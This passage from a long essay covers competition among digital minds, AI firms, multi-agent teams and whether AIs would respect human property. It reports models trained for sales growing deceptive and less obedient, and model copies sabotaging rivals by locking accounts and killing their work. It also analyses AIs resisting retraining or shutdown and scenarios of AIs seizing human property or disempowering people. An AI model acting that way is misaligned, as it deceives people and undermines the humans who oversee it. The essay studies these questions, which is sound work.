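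Some of these changes are tiny. Llama's increase of about three misleading sales pitches in 1,024 could easily be chance, but the rise in Qwen's false posts from about 17 to 49 is very unlikely to be. The trained Llama's sales pitch also won 520 of 925 comparisons by real people, or 56 percent, so the gains in persuasion weren't limited to simulated readers.

In the vending-machine tests, Andon Labs suspected that training rewards dishonest conduct but could compare only finished models. El and Zou's experiment helps address this question because it compared the same model before and after training. However, they didn't train another copy on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change may come from additional training of any kind.

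The simulated readers also saw only the messages, not the facts behind them, so a false claim that sounded good could never lose a sale. Real customers return goods and write bad reviews, and American law forbids deceptive selling. Where buyers can check what they are told, competition may favour honesty. El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful, so selecting for popularity weakened their obedience to that instruction. Owners may have to choose between a more obedient mind and one that sells better.

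### When selection is weak

Selection has little effect if every copy stays the same. Bostrom notes that uploads could check each copy against the original before running it, which would remove copying errors. But minds also change by learning, and new combinations of modules can behave in unexpected ways. Preventing all such change would require a society so static that Bostrom considers it undesirable in itself. Checking copies also wouldn't prevent selection if some of the first uploads are already glad to give up leisure to make more copies.

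The goals of AI systems may be easier to keep stable. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that people could restore a system whose goals have drifted to an earlier state. But its owner might prefer to keep the changed version if it earns more.

A trait must also stay useful for a long time. The calculation for the two lineages assumes that frugality is just as useful in the 94th doubling as in the first. Assadi argues that rapid technological change has prevented any one set of practices from taking over the world, because conditions change before any set can finish spreading. AI companies now replace their models within months, so no single model lasts long enough to take over. Training methods last longer, and companies are likely to copy the methods behind models that sell well.

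Selection also depends on the number of lineages. If three companies supply nearly all digital minds, customers can choose among only three characters, and a company with little competition can keep a trait that loses it some sales. But all three may train their models to please the same customers, and then the characters will converge even if no company fails.

Governments could change which traits give a lineage an advantage. In the example of the two lineages, a tax that took one in eleven of the frugal lineage's new copies would reduce its growth factor to 2.0 and remove its advantage. Bostrom would rather tax outsourced thinking and subsidize minds that value play than ban outsourcing outright, because businesses could still use mindless modules where they are most useful. He doesn't think private generosity would be enough. A million people may want playful minds to exist in the distant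 future, but each can see that a personal contribution would make almost no difference.

A country that taxed its most productive minds would fall behind countries that didn't, and selection would then operate among countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control this selection. A stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced, would count as one. He acknowledges that a singleton could be an oppressive regime that nobody could ever remove.

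Hanson (2008) likewise says in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that which personalities prevail in space will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, and over thousands of years they took most of the land.

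Assadi lists three things that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation among separate powers, and a large advantage for defenders, which would let each community live as it liked without being conquered. If each had an even chance of arising when the others had failed, the chance of getting none would be one in eight, and an evolutionary future would be at least that likely if nothing else could prevent it.

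## Cooperation between copies: shared aims or contracts

A frugal lineage can overtake a musical one even if its copies don't care about each other. The lineage is only a family if each copy works for itself, but it acts as a single huge competitor if all the copies share an aim. The competing unit could also be a firm that owns copies from several lineages, or a whole state. Shulman expected close-knit lineages to win, while Hanson expected copies to deal with each other much as people do, through property and contracts.

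### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that evolution favours self-sacrifice more strongly when a group gains more from cooperating, as with the cells of a body or the ants in a nest. He thought emulations would gain a great deal from cooperating, because a group whose members accept deletion can work in ways that copies who want to live would resist.

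Such a group could always work at its best. Suppose an accountant finishes six tax returns an hour at her peak, but averages two an hour over a full day because she gets tired and bored and has to sleep. If her lineage saves her peak state and starts a fresh copy from it every hour, it gets three times as much work from the same computer. For a longer job, one copy studies the client's records, then the lineage saves her, and copies of that version do the job in short pieces. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. But each copy is deleted at the end of her hour, and a copy who cared mainly about herself would rather escape.

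The group could also train its members by trial and error. It would teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, make the best performer the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also test changes to the emulation software that imitate drugs or brain surgery. Most such changes would probably leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so the method works only if the group can delete the failures and reuse their hardware. Some discoveries would help only copies of the mind they came from, so a lineage's lead over its rivals would grow over time.

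Similar methods could produce loyalty. Every copy starts with the motives of the saved version, so the group can test copies in staged situations, inspect their software and choose a version it trusts. It then replaces each working copy with a fresh one before experience changes its values.

Finally, a loyal lineage could limit its own numbers. An improved mind is expensive to develop, and if its copies multiply freely, competition between them leaves little money to repay the developer. Patents and copyright might help, but Shulman expected unprecedented temptations to piracy, because labour would be a far larger share of business costs than any software is today. Copies who wanted the lineage to prosper would limit their numbers even without legal restrictions.

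Shulman didn't think this would require strange people. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. He acknowledged that the survey asked about a copy that replaces the original, not copies running alongside her. But a soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Even an emulation who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to make them loyal to each other. If she is about to become two copies and cares about both equally, she will want each to care about the other.

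### How a modest advantage removes rivals

Shulman argued that even a modest productivity advantage would be enough in a market where everyone else earns only their running cost. Suppose an ordinary copy does work worth $10,000 a year and hardware for one copy also costs $10,000 a year. A superorganism gets 20 percent more work out of the same hardware, so each of its copies earns $12,000. As it rents more hardware, the price goes up:

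| Yearly price of hardware for one copy | Ordinary copy's surplus | Superorganism's surplus per copy |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| $11,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| $12,000 | −$2,000 | $0 |

At the starting price of hardware, every five of the superorganism's copies earn enough extra to pay for a sixth. If the price rises above $10,000, ordinary copies without savings can't pay for their hardware and stop running. If factories can make more hardware at the old price, the extra work lowers wages instead, with the same effect. When wages fall by 10 percent, an ordinary copy earns $9,000 and can't cover its costs, while a superorganism's copy earns $10,800 and still can.

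The result depends on how poor the rivals are. If ordinary copies earned $20,000 and hardware cost $10,000, the same 20 percent would make the superorganism richer, but the price of hardware would have to double before its rivals were at risk of being unable to afford it. Copies with savings or rent from land could also hold out longer.

### From lineages to states

A government could forbid such lineages, but Shulman expected emulation economies to double every few weeks, so a country that allowed them might quickly overtake one that didn't. He also thought these lineages would be more willing to fight. In his example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and either can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. For people who care about their own survival, attacking means a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism would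 regard the same losses as no worse than its everyday deletions, because it could replace the dead as it built new hardware with captured resources. If its population doubled every month, it would recover in a little over three months.

The example assumes that retaliation can't destroy what the superorganism values. If it also risked losing its saved templates or the cause its members serve by attacking, ordinary deterrence would still work.

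Shulman also saw a peaceful route to a singleton. A ruling lineage could copy one trusted saved state billions of times to staff an army, a civil service and a police force, and replace each officer before its views drifted. It could have one such officer for every other resident. Such a force could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

Two states run by different superorganisms could enforce treaties they would otherwise have no reason to trust. They would set up inspection teams with copies from both sides, working inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering. Each inspector could raise the alarm independently. The inspectors' messages would be short and public so that they couldn't hide codes. The states would also regularly reset the inspectors to saved versions so that they couldn't carry military secrets home. If more states joined, the system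 could grow into a world government.

Shulman thought emulations would want a singleton, since unrestrained competition would push every lineage into risky changes to its own minds. He concluded that superorganisms make a singleton with bad values more likely, but the endless competition that Bostrom feared less likely. He advised choosing and cultivating the first emulations carefully, so that any singleton they formed would keep more of what humans value.

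### Hanson's case for contracts

Hanson replied in October 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thought Shulman was picturing a mind's values as a small file that any number of copies could easily share. Hanson doubted that values separate so cleanly from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. Both evolution and human organisations have achieved much closer agreement on small scales than on large ones, so that a brain is more unified than a family and a firm more than a nation.

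He also pointed out that agents with identical values can still coordinate badly. Two volunteers who both want to rescue every flood victim may drive to the same house.

Another objection is that copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind with all their skills. A lineage that keeps resetting every copy to a single version has to pick the one that does best on average. If that version is 80 percent as good at law as the best lawyer, a 20 percent gain from always working at peak raises it only to 96 percent, and specialists will outcompete it. The lineage could keep a separate template for each job, which Shulman's method of saving a copy after it has studied a task seems to allow. But values could diverge further with each new template, and the lineage still couldn't combine what its lawyers and accountants learn.

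Hanson also suspected that making human minds more loyal would weaken them in other ways, such as by reducing mental agility, because evolution and culture have long shaped them to fit into loyal teams.

Hanson thought property, contracts and trade could easily provide most of the gains Shulman described. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them, and more efficient farmers often displaced them, without any shared devotion to a cause. Unlike farmers, emulations can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. For example, an emulation may agree that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. He expected some selection for minds that accept such deals peacefully, but much less than loyalty to a superorganism would need. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving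 them, so applying the same rights within a lineage would take little extra effort.

Contracts of this kind are unusually easy to enforce when somebody else controls the hardware, because that person can switch the copy off. They are weaker in two of Shulman's other cases, because no court can hold states at war to their promises and a court may never find out about secret copies. Hanson's reply is therefore more convincing about everyday work than about war or piracy.

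He accepted that workers who are all copies of one intensely trained emulation would coordinate a bit better than strangers. He expected this to produce somewhat larger groups, but saw no reason why they would grow to include a whole civilisation.

AI developers already do much of what Shulman described, and they don't need the model's consent. Because every AI company can do this, none gains the advantage that a superorganism would have over emulations who refuse to be deleted.

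### Why firms stop growing

Economists have long asked how large a group can become. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms avoid many of the costs of using a market, such as finding out prices and negotiating a contract for each exchange, because a manager can tell people what to do. According to Coase, one big firm doesn't produce everything because each further transaction eventually costs more to organise, and managers of larger firms make more mistakes about where to put people and materials. Both problems get worse as the firm's activities become more varied. A firm grows until organising one more transaction itself costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

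Suppose every market purchase costs $50 to arrange, while the cost of organising a transaction inside the firm starts near zero and rises by one cent with each transaction. The firm will organise 5,000 transactions itself and buy in the rest. If digital workers halve the cost of organising, the firm will organise 10,000. If they also halve the cost of using the market, the number returns to 5,000, and if they cut that cost to $10 instead, it falls to 2,000. Coase similarly argued that the telephone would make firms smaller if it cut the cost of using markets more than the cost of organising.

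Digital minds could lower both costs. Copies may be easier to manage than strangers, but software agents can also bargain cheaply with outsiders, as Claude did for Anthropic's employees. Hanson suggested in 2008 that minds could prove they mean to keep a promise. If they can, firms will have less reason to bring work in-house.

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that the cost of coordinating people within a firm grows faster than their number, and that much of this cost comes from their differing aims. Employers have to monitor staff, staff hide information, and departments work against each other. If every worker were an AI that reliably served the chief executive's intentions, nearly all these costs would disappear. Dai saw no reason, based on efficiency alone, why copies of one AI shouldn't run the whole economy. Unlike Shulman's argument, this one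 doesn't depend on emulations or on anyone's views about death.

Loyalty would not remove all of Coase's limits, however. A manager can send perfectly loyal workers to the wrong place.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay he was only 25 percent sure was roughly right (*What fully automated firms will look like*, 2025), imagined Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned, through summaries or direct changes to its parameters. If that works, it answers Hanson's objection that copies can't pool their skills. Patel expected much larger firms, but not necessarily a single one, because a firm's internal plans can drift away from what customers want, and profits and losses provide an outside check. He also expected a worse conflict of interest between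 executives and shareholders, since the AI executives would know everything about the firm and the shareholders almost nothing.

### Large teams of identical agents

By 2026, developers were running teams of dozens to a thousand copies of the same model. Teams whose copies all have the same instructions show which coordination problems remain when there is little conflict between aims.

One of these burdens is communication. If every agent may need to talk to every other, *n* agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that communication overhead grew faster than the number of agents, although it tested no more than nine. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), a test where agents gave up nothing by helping others, GPT-5-mini's per-agent efficiency fell from 95.1 percent in teams of 10 to 30.3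 percent in teams of 20. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that adding agents raised efficiency per agent at first and lowered it later, and that limiting which agents talk to each other reduced the loss. For example, 999 helpers who report only to one leader need 999 links instead of 499,500.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates how much collaboration between agents can depend on structure. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had written the first complete version that a computer could check. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements still need proving and how they depend on each other. The work took 11 days and about six billion tokens of output.

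*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many tokens as the first attempt. No researcher steered them, and they claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database. They also had a newer model and 47 proved lemmas from the first attempt, so the number of agents alone doesn't explain the speed. In other runs, teams of 100 agents on a single shared machine often exhausted its memory, disk or processor, but giving each agent its own virtual machine solved that.

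Proofs suit large teams unusually well because a computer checks every step, so an agent can build on another's lemma without having to trust it. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that communication helps when agents have plenty of computing power and can measure their progress. On a set of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of agents that shared notes solved as many as a group four times its size whose agents worked alone. Independent agents sometimes did better when progress was hard to measure or computing power was short.

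Building a video game has no such check. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of 10 to 80 agents that each spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Larger teams got a smaller share of their proposed changes into the game. A team of 80 Claude Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes, most of which were never dealt with. Teams using the later Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because the agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got their work accepted. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

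Identical agents also tend to make the same choice at the same time. When 30 copies started a project together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents competing for space in a job queue submitted 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. In a firm of copies, every worker can make a mistake that only one employee might make in a human firm, which strengthens Patel's case for an outside check.

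Copies also don't automatically pool what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the shared facts favoured the wrong option and the decisive facts were scattered among the members. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Merging minds, as Patel imagines, might remove this problem, but agents that exchange messages still have it.

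Some teams of copies invent rules much like those people use. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 copies of GPT-6.1 Sol that had three hours in Minecraft to "build a thriving civilization". They stripped the nearby trees within 90 seconds, then spent much of the time rationing food in crowded shelters. They set up a ration ledger, written rules and permits. They also sent about 5,900 messages, many to ask Ada for approval, who led the colony because her name came first in the directory. Although they shared one goal, they relied on something like Hanson's institutions to divide scarce food.

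### Copies with different owners

Copies of an AI model often work for different people with conflicting aims. Anthropic had three copies of the same model rewrite one program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Copies of every model tested soon began sabotaging their rivals, for instance by locking their accounts or running scripts that repeatedly shut down their work. 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

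*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the problem in everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a group food order. In all four settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget.

In these experiments, users or assignments competed, not lineages, as with the two charities that bid for chips to run the same model. A lineage of AI models would become a competitor in its own right only if its copies shared a lasting aim that overrode their users' instructions. Otherwise, the advantages of scale that Dai described would go to whoever gives the instructions, and would be largest for an owner who could put many copies to work on one plan.

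## Whether competing AIs would respect human property

If AIs do most of the work, people will live mainly on what they own, which is safe only while the law protects it. By then AIs would be running most firms, and perhaps most courts and police forces, so human owners, who would no longer produce much, would depend on AIs to uphold their property rights.

### The exchange under "Wrapping Up"

Hanson gave his reasons for expecting this in "Wrapping Up", a post of 7 December 2008 reprinted with its comments in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He wrote that people evolved ways of bonding in pairs and small groups, but that these do little to keep the peace among millions of strangers. Strangers cooperate because they dislike risk, because they mostly want the same resources and fighting destroys those, and because property rights and similar institutions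 let them enforce deals that benefit both sides. He expected emulations to behave the same way, and to refrain from exterminating humans mainly because doing so "would threaten the institutions ems use to keep peace with each other".

Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was crediting institutions with effects that come from honour, because people feel bound by their agreements even when they could get away with breaking them. He pointed to Zimbabwe and other failed states, where police routinely stop buses to collect bribes. Truly selfish police, he wrote, would shoot the passengers and loot their bodies unless they expected to collect more bribes from them later. He argued that AIs that could read one another's source code would not need honour, and could agree to exclude the slow, defenceless and unproductive humans from the system, which he called "a trivial coordination problem". He also thought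 Hanson had left out a weak point, which was that even if competition stopped any one AI from getting far ahead of the others, it would not stop AIs as a group from getting far ahead of humans.

Hanson replied that selfish people would need extra policing mainly at the local level, where people now have evolved instincts to help, and that large-scale cooperation would be no harder than it is today. AIs would need institutions too, and he thought it "far from easy" to organise the extermination of humans while keeping those institutions intact. He also asked why Yudkowsky assumed that an AI would be wholly selfish just because nobody had designed it to be friendly.

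### When taking pays

Much of this disagreement comes down to one probability. Let G be what AIs would gain by taking human property, p the chance that taking it would wreck the institutions they rely on, and L what that breakdown would cost them. Taking pays when

G > p × L

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on LessWrong, G is the full value of the property minus both the cost of stealing it and the value of anything the human owners would have produced with it.

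Suppose the AIs' own wealth is 100 units and a breakdown would destroy half of it.

| Gain from taking | Cost of a breakdown | Taking pays if the chance of a breakdown is below |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 80% |
| 5 | 50 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 0.1% |

With a gain of 5, Hanson needs the chance of a breakdown to be above 10 percent, and Yudkowsky needs it to be below. With a gain of 0.5, Yudkowsky needs the AIs to be more than 99 percent sure that their own rights would survive. The less humans own, the easier Hanson's position is to defend. Growth also strengthens his position if human holdings stay the same size while the AI economy becomes ten times larger, as in the last row. But if people own shares in the whole economy, their wealth would grow with it, and the AIs' gain from taking it would grow as fast as their loss from a breakdown.

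Two days after "Wrapping Up", Hanson himself doubted that anyone would enforce a system that gave most future income to a few ancient owners. He expected future minds to keep the peace among themselves by respecting more limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight. Even a tiny fraction of such a rich economy would be plenty to live on. His doubt fits badly with Caplan's picture of humans who own 90 percent of the world's financial assets. Yudkowsky asked how a poor majority of AIs would replace the old system. The question matters because if AIs can cancel the claims of very rich owners and keep the rest of the law, they can evidently take property selectively without the legal system breaking down.

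The inequality also treats AIs as a single decision-maker. A faction might keep the whole gain while others bear most of the loss. If it owns a fifth of all AI wealth, it loses only 10 of the 50 units a breakdown destroys, so taking 5 units benefits it on average whenever the chance of a breakdown is below 50 percent.

Law exists partly to deter such factions. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants the group to abandon a minority must recruit a majority before somebody reports the plot. Suppose each AI that hears of the plot has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. A plot that needs 100 AIs then stays secret 37 percent of the time, and one that needs 1,000 almost never does. Hanson likewise says in Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that any one AI among a million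 would have to avoid angering all the others.

This protection is much weaker if the AIs don't decide independently. A thousand copies of one model might all join the plot or all refuse. So far AI agents have been bad at conspiring, and in the vending-machine cartel GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its partners immediately. But those agents couldn't read each other's source code, as the AIs Yudkowsky describes could.

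### Russia, Alaska and Tasmania

In Filan's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi defends a version of Hanson's argument. All the property in Alaska is worth roughly a trillion dollars, and the other 49 states could change the constitution and divide it among themselves. Assadi thinks they don't because every other owner would realise that they might be next. Owners who expect to lose their property soon have little reason to maintain it, for example by cleaning the floors of a restaurant.

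His historical example is "war communism", the policy under which the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all of Russia's land and factories after 1917. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and Moscow and St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation wasn't the only cause of the collapse. And because the Bolsheviks attacked private ownership in general, the case is better evidence that a breakdown of property rights does great damage than that taking one group's property causes such a breakdown.

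Filan and Assadi also discuss Tasmania, which is closer to what Yudkowsky feared. In the 1820s and early 1830s, British colonists killed or drove out nearly all of the island's Aboriginal people and took their land. The colonists' property law survived, and their courts kept protecting settlers' farms from other settlers. Settlers had little reason to think they would be next, since everyone could see which group was losing its land.

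Peaceful societies are harder to interpret. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that nobody conspires to rob left-handed people, but most people wouldn't want to even if they could get away with it, so compassion may explain what Hanson credits to law. Criminals and hated minorities make a better test, because many people would happily take their property. The post's author suspects that these groups still fare much better than they would without law, but hadn't looked into it closely.

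### One law for humans and AIs

Unlike Aboriginal Tasmanians, who did not hold their land under the same law as the settlers, human owners in an AI economy would at least start out under the same property law as the AIs. Whether they kept that protection might depend on how clear the distinction between humans and AIs was.

A clear line between humans and AIs makes it safer for AIs to seize human property, because each AI can guess which side the others will join without risky plotting, and because the seizure looks like a special case that nobody will repeat. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore warns against giving humans and AIs separate laws. It favors a world with many kinds of robots and human-machine mixtures, where nobody could easily say who belonged to which side.

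Hanson had reached similar advice by thinking about migration. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he reports asking his students what sort of future robots they would want. Most wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. He answered that people forced to move abroad would look for a country that valued their skills, sold good things cheaply and protected them from theft, not one full of sickly, stupid people. Once robots can do everything better than humans, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in, because retirees have no skills to offer and mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought humans could have a long and prosperous retirement if robots used the same law among themselves as they used with humans.

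In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he wrote that peace between distant strangers depends far more on ways to make commitments and monitor important acts than on empathy. He therefore advised that people and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both, and that they settle disputes through the same institutions.

A commenter on the 2009 post objected that if engineers can build robots that obey the law, they can presumably give them other good values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, another LessWrong post, makes the related objection that trading with the world economy is good, but it would be far better if the world economy wanted above all to please you. Hanson's advice is more convincing as a fallback in case developers try to give AIs good values and fail.

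### Legal rights for AIs

Hanson's argument has little force for AIs that have no rights. An AI that owns no property loses nothing if property law breaks down, so L is zero and any gain from taking human property is worthwhile. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from this problem in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) and argue that present law pushes humans and capable AIs towards war.

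Today AI systems belong to the companies that build them. An AI that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 percent, so the owner will want to retrain it or switch it off. Either would prevent the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist, and its resistance gives humans more reason to disable it. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. These payoffs, chosen for illustration, have that structure:

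| | AIs leave humans alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AIs alone | 3 each | Humans 0, AIs 4 |
| Humans attack | Humans 4, AIs 0 | 1 each |

If the humans hold back, the AIs get 4 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the humans attack, the AIs get 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back. The humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1.

Several obvious remedies fail in this model. Threatening to punish AIs adds little, because they already expect humans to shut them down. A legal right not to be shut down isn't credible, because humans could withdraw it later. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be unenforceable, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue.

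Salib and Goldstein propose instead to let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. In Filan's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an earlier episode of the same podcast, Salib gives the example of an AI that gets computing time in exchange for a cure for one kind of cancer. A court could enforce that deal under their proposal, but not under current law. If OpenAI emptied a digital wallet belonging to one of its models today, the law would treat the money as OpenAI's.

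Each such trade leaves both sides better off and lets them trade again. Suppose trade adds half a unit a year to each side's payoff from peace. After ten years, peace is worth 8 to each side, twice as much as a successful attack. But a side that expects an attack still gets 1 by fighting and 0 by holding back. So even though peace is now the best outcome for both, each side still has to trust the other not to attack.

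Rights also give AIs something to lose, such as savings that can be taken as a fine. Salib and Goldstein therefore think rights would make it possible to deter AIs from fraud or violence in the ways that work on people and companies.

The proposal works best for AIs of middling strength. Salib told Filan that the dilemma disappears if an AI has nothing to fear from humans, because it may then do better in a war than by sharing the world. The value of future trade would still restrain it, but only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect human labour to keep some value for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. But if wages fall very low, AIs lose little by ending the trade. Renting out land doesn't solve this, since an AI that seized the land would no longer pay rent.

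Barnett's wage forecast points to that danger, but he reached similar conclusions about rights. In a forum post also titled *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Barnett (2024) recommended a draft of the paper and said that it matched many of his own thoughts. He has argued that most AIs would do better inside a system of trade and law than by fighting it. An AI that wanted paperclips, for example, could buy them. He makes an exception for an AI that values theft for its own sake. A very strong AI might be another exception, since it could take the paperclip factory without paying.

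### AIs that fear becoming obsolete

Assadi's version doesn't require humans to sell anything. He imagines three generations of AIs, with A the weakest and C the strongest, and humans weaker than all of them. If the AIs took humans' property because humans were useless, the A models would notice that newer models will one day make them useless too. By then the A models might have savings, which they could lose under the precedent they had helped set. So they have a selfish reason to defend human owners.

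Filan objected that the AIs could take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi answered that this rule would give the A models no lasting safety, because they expect to stop producing anything themselves. Even C models that never expected to become obsolete might decide against taking property, because weaker AIs could stop working for them or demand higher wages. Suppose the weaker AIs do 40 units of work a year. If fear for their savings cut that by 15 percent, the C models' economy would lose 6 units a year, more than a one-off gain of 5 from taking the property.

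Because AIs can copy themselves, they have a motive to attack weaker rivals that Alaska's neighbours don't have. Filan pointed out that if the strongest AIs destroyed the weaker ones, they could run copies of themselves on the captured hardware. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could wreck their own data centres first, and that small models might always be the cheapest choice for simple work. Neither was sure how hard it would be to protect computers from sabotage.

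The argument also assumes that AIs can't stay useful forever by upgrading themselves. Assadi asked why humans couldn't then upgrade too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, because engineers could design them for it, whereas brains didn't evolve to accept improvements. If he is right, the strongest AIs may never see themselves in the humans' position.

A company also has little reason to pay for training an AI that will keep its own wages. Filan had suggested that giving AIs rights might in effect pause AI development. Assadi thinks developers could train AIs to hand over most of what they earn, or the law could give developers a share. Filan replied that anyone who can train AIs to be that obedient has little need for property rights as protection. Assadi answered that the first AIs may be obedient but later generations may become less so, and that the rights should be in place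 before then. He would give the rights only to AIs with persistent desires, which he didn't think current models had. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the automation company where Barnett works, so he too has a commercial interest in AI development continuing.

### Losing influence without theft

AIs could take human property without openly stealing it. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* concedes that a majority can quietly take from a minority "under the guise of justice". If a new tax would gain AIs 0.5 units, with a 0.1 percent chance of setting off a breakdown that would lose them 50 units, their expected loss would be 0.05 units, a tenth of the gain. If human owners had to sell land to pay an annual tax of 3 percent of its value, they would lose half of it in about 23 years. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger as a reason to expect AIs to avoid a sudden seizure than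 as a reason to expect them to avoid a long series of small legal changes.

Humans might also lose control without anyone deciding to take anything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, and voting and consumer choice lose some of their force. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn affect the economy. No AI has to break the law or seek power, and they think the loss could become practically irreversible.

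Compound growth can produce part of this effect by itself. Suppose humans and AI-run firms each own half of all wealth. Human wealth grows by 10 percent a year because people spend much of their income, while the firms reinvest theirs and their wealth grows by 30 percent. After 20 years, humans are nearly seven times richer but own only about 3 percent of all wealth.

Hanson would stress that humans become richer. His *Seek Peace, Not Values* treats being outbid by the rich as a reasonable fear, but mainly for things in limited supply, such as homes with a sea view. He thought modest savings and secure property rights could support many descendants. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people with very little influence can't count on those rights staying secure.

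Shared institutions would still give humans some protection, because a measure such as a tax on idle land would also hurt AIs that owned idle land. They would give much less protection where humans and AIs have different needs. For example, a legislature that answered mainly to AI-run firms could abolish limits on air pollution without violating anyone's property rights, even though humans need to breathe the air and AIs don't.

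## Economic growth when workers can be manufactured

A small share of a very large economy can make its owner rich, so human prospects depend partly on how fast an economy of digital minds would grow. Hanson came to expect such an economy to double every month or faster, but his first formal model gave more cautious estimates. That model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (September 1998), changes the standard textbook model of growth in one important way, by letting investors buy workers the way they buy machines.

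### A growth model with machine workers

Output Y depends on the level of technology A and on three inputs:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Mᶜ

L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, from factories to education. The exponents measure how much each input affects output. Hanson sets labour's exponent, a, at 0.25, so 1 percent more labour adds about 0.25 percent to output. He sets b at 0.5 and c at 0.02. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70 percent. He assumed these diminishing returns to keep his estimates low. One could interpret the missing 0.23 as land and other things that nobody can manufacture.

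Labour consists of humans and machine workers, and a machine worker costs the same as an ordinary computer. As long as computers are expensive, it is more profitable to use them in the few jobs that suit them best than to replace people with them, so nobody buys machine workers. During this period, human wages rise with output per person.

Once computers are cheap enough, an investor can spend the same money on an ordinary computer or on a machine worker. If machine workers earned more, investors would buy them until their wages fell, so in the end both must earn the same. The earnings have to cover interest on the purchase price and the value the computer loses while its owner holds it:

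wage = (interest rate + rate at which computer prices fall) × price of a computer

Suppose a computer that can run one worker costs $20,000, and its price halves every two years, a continuous rate of about 35 percent a year. Investors want a return of 50 percent a year, as they might in a very fast-growing economy. To cover both the return and the fall in price, the worker must earn 85 percent of the computer's price, or $17,000 a year. Two years later the computer costs $10,000 and the wage is $8,500. A human who does the same job gets the same pay. In this model the wage keeps falling with the price of the computer, whereas the contract lawyer's pay fell to a fixed running cost.

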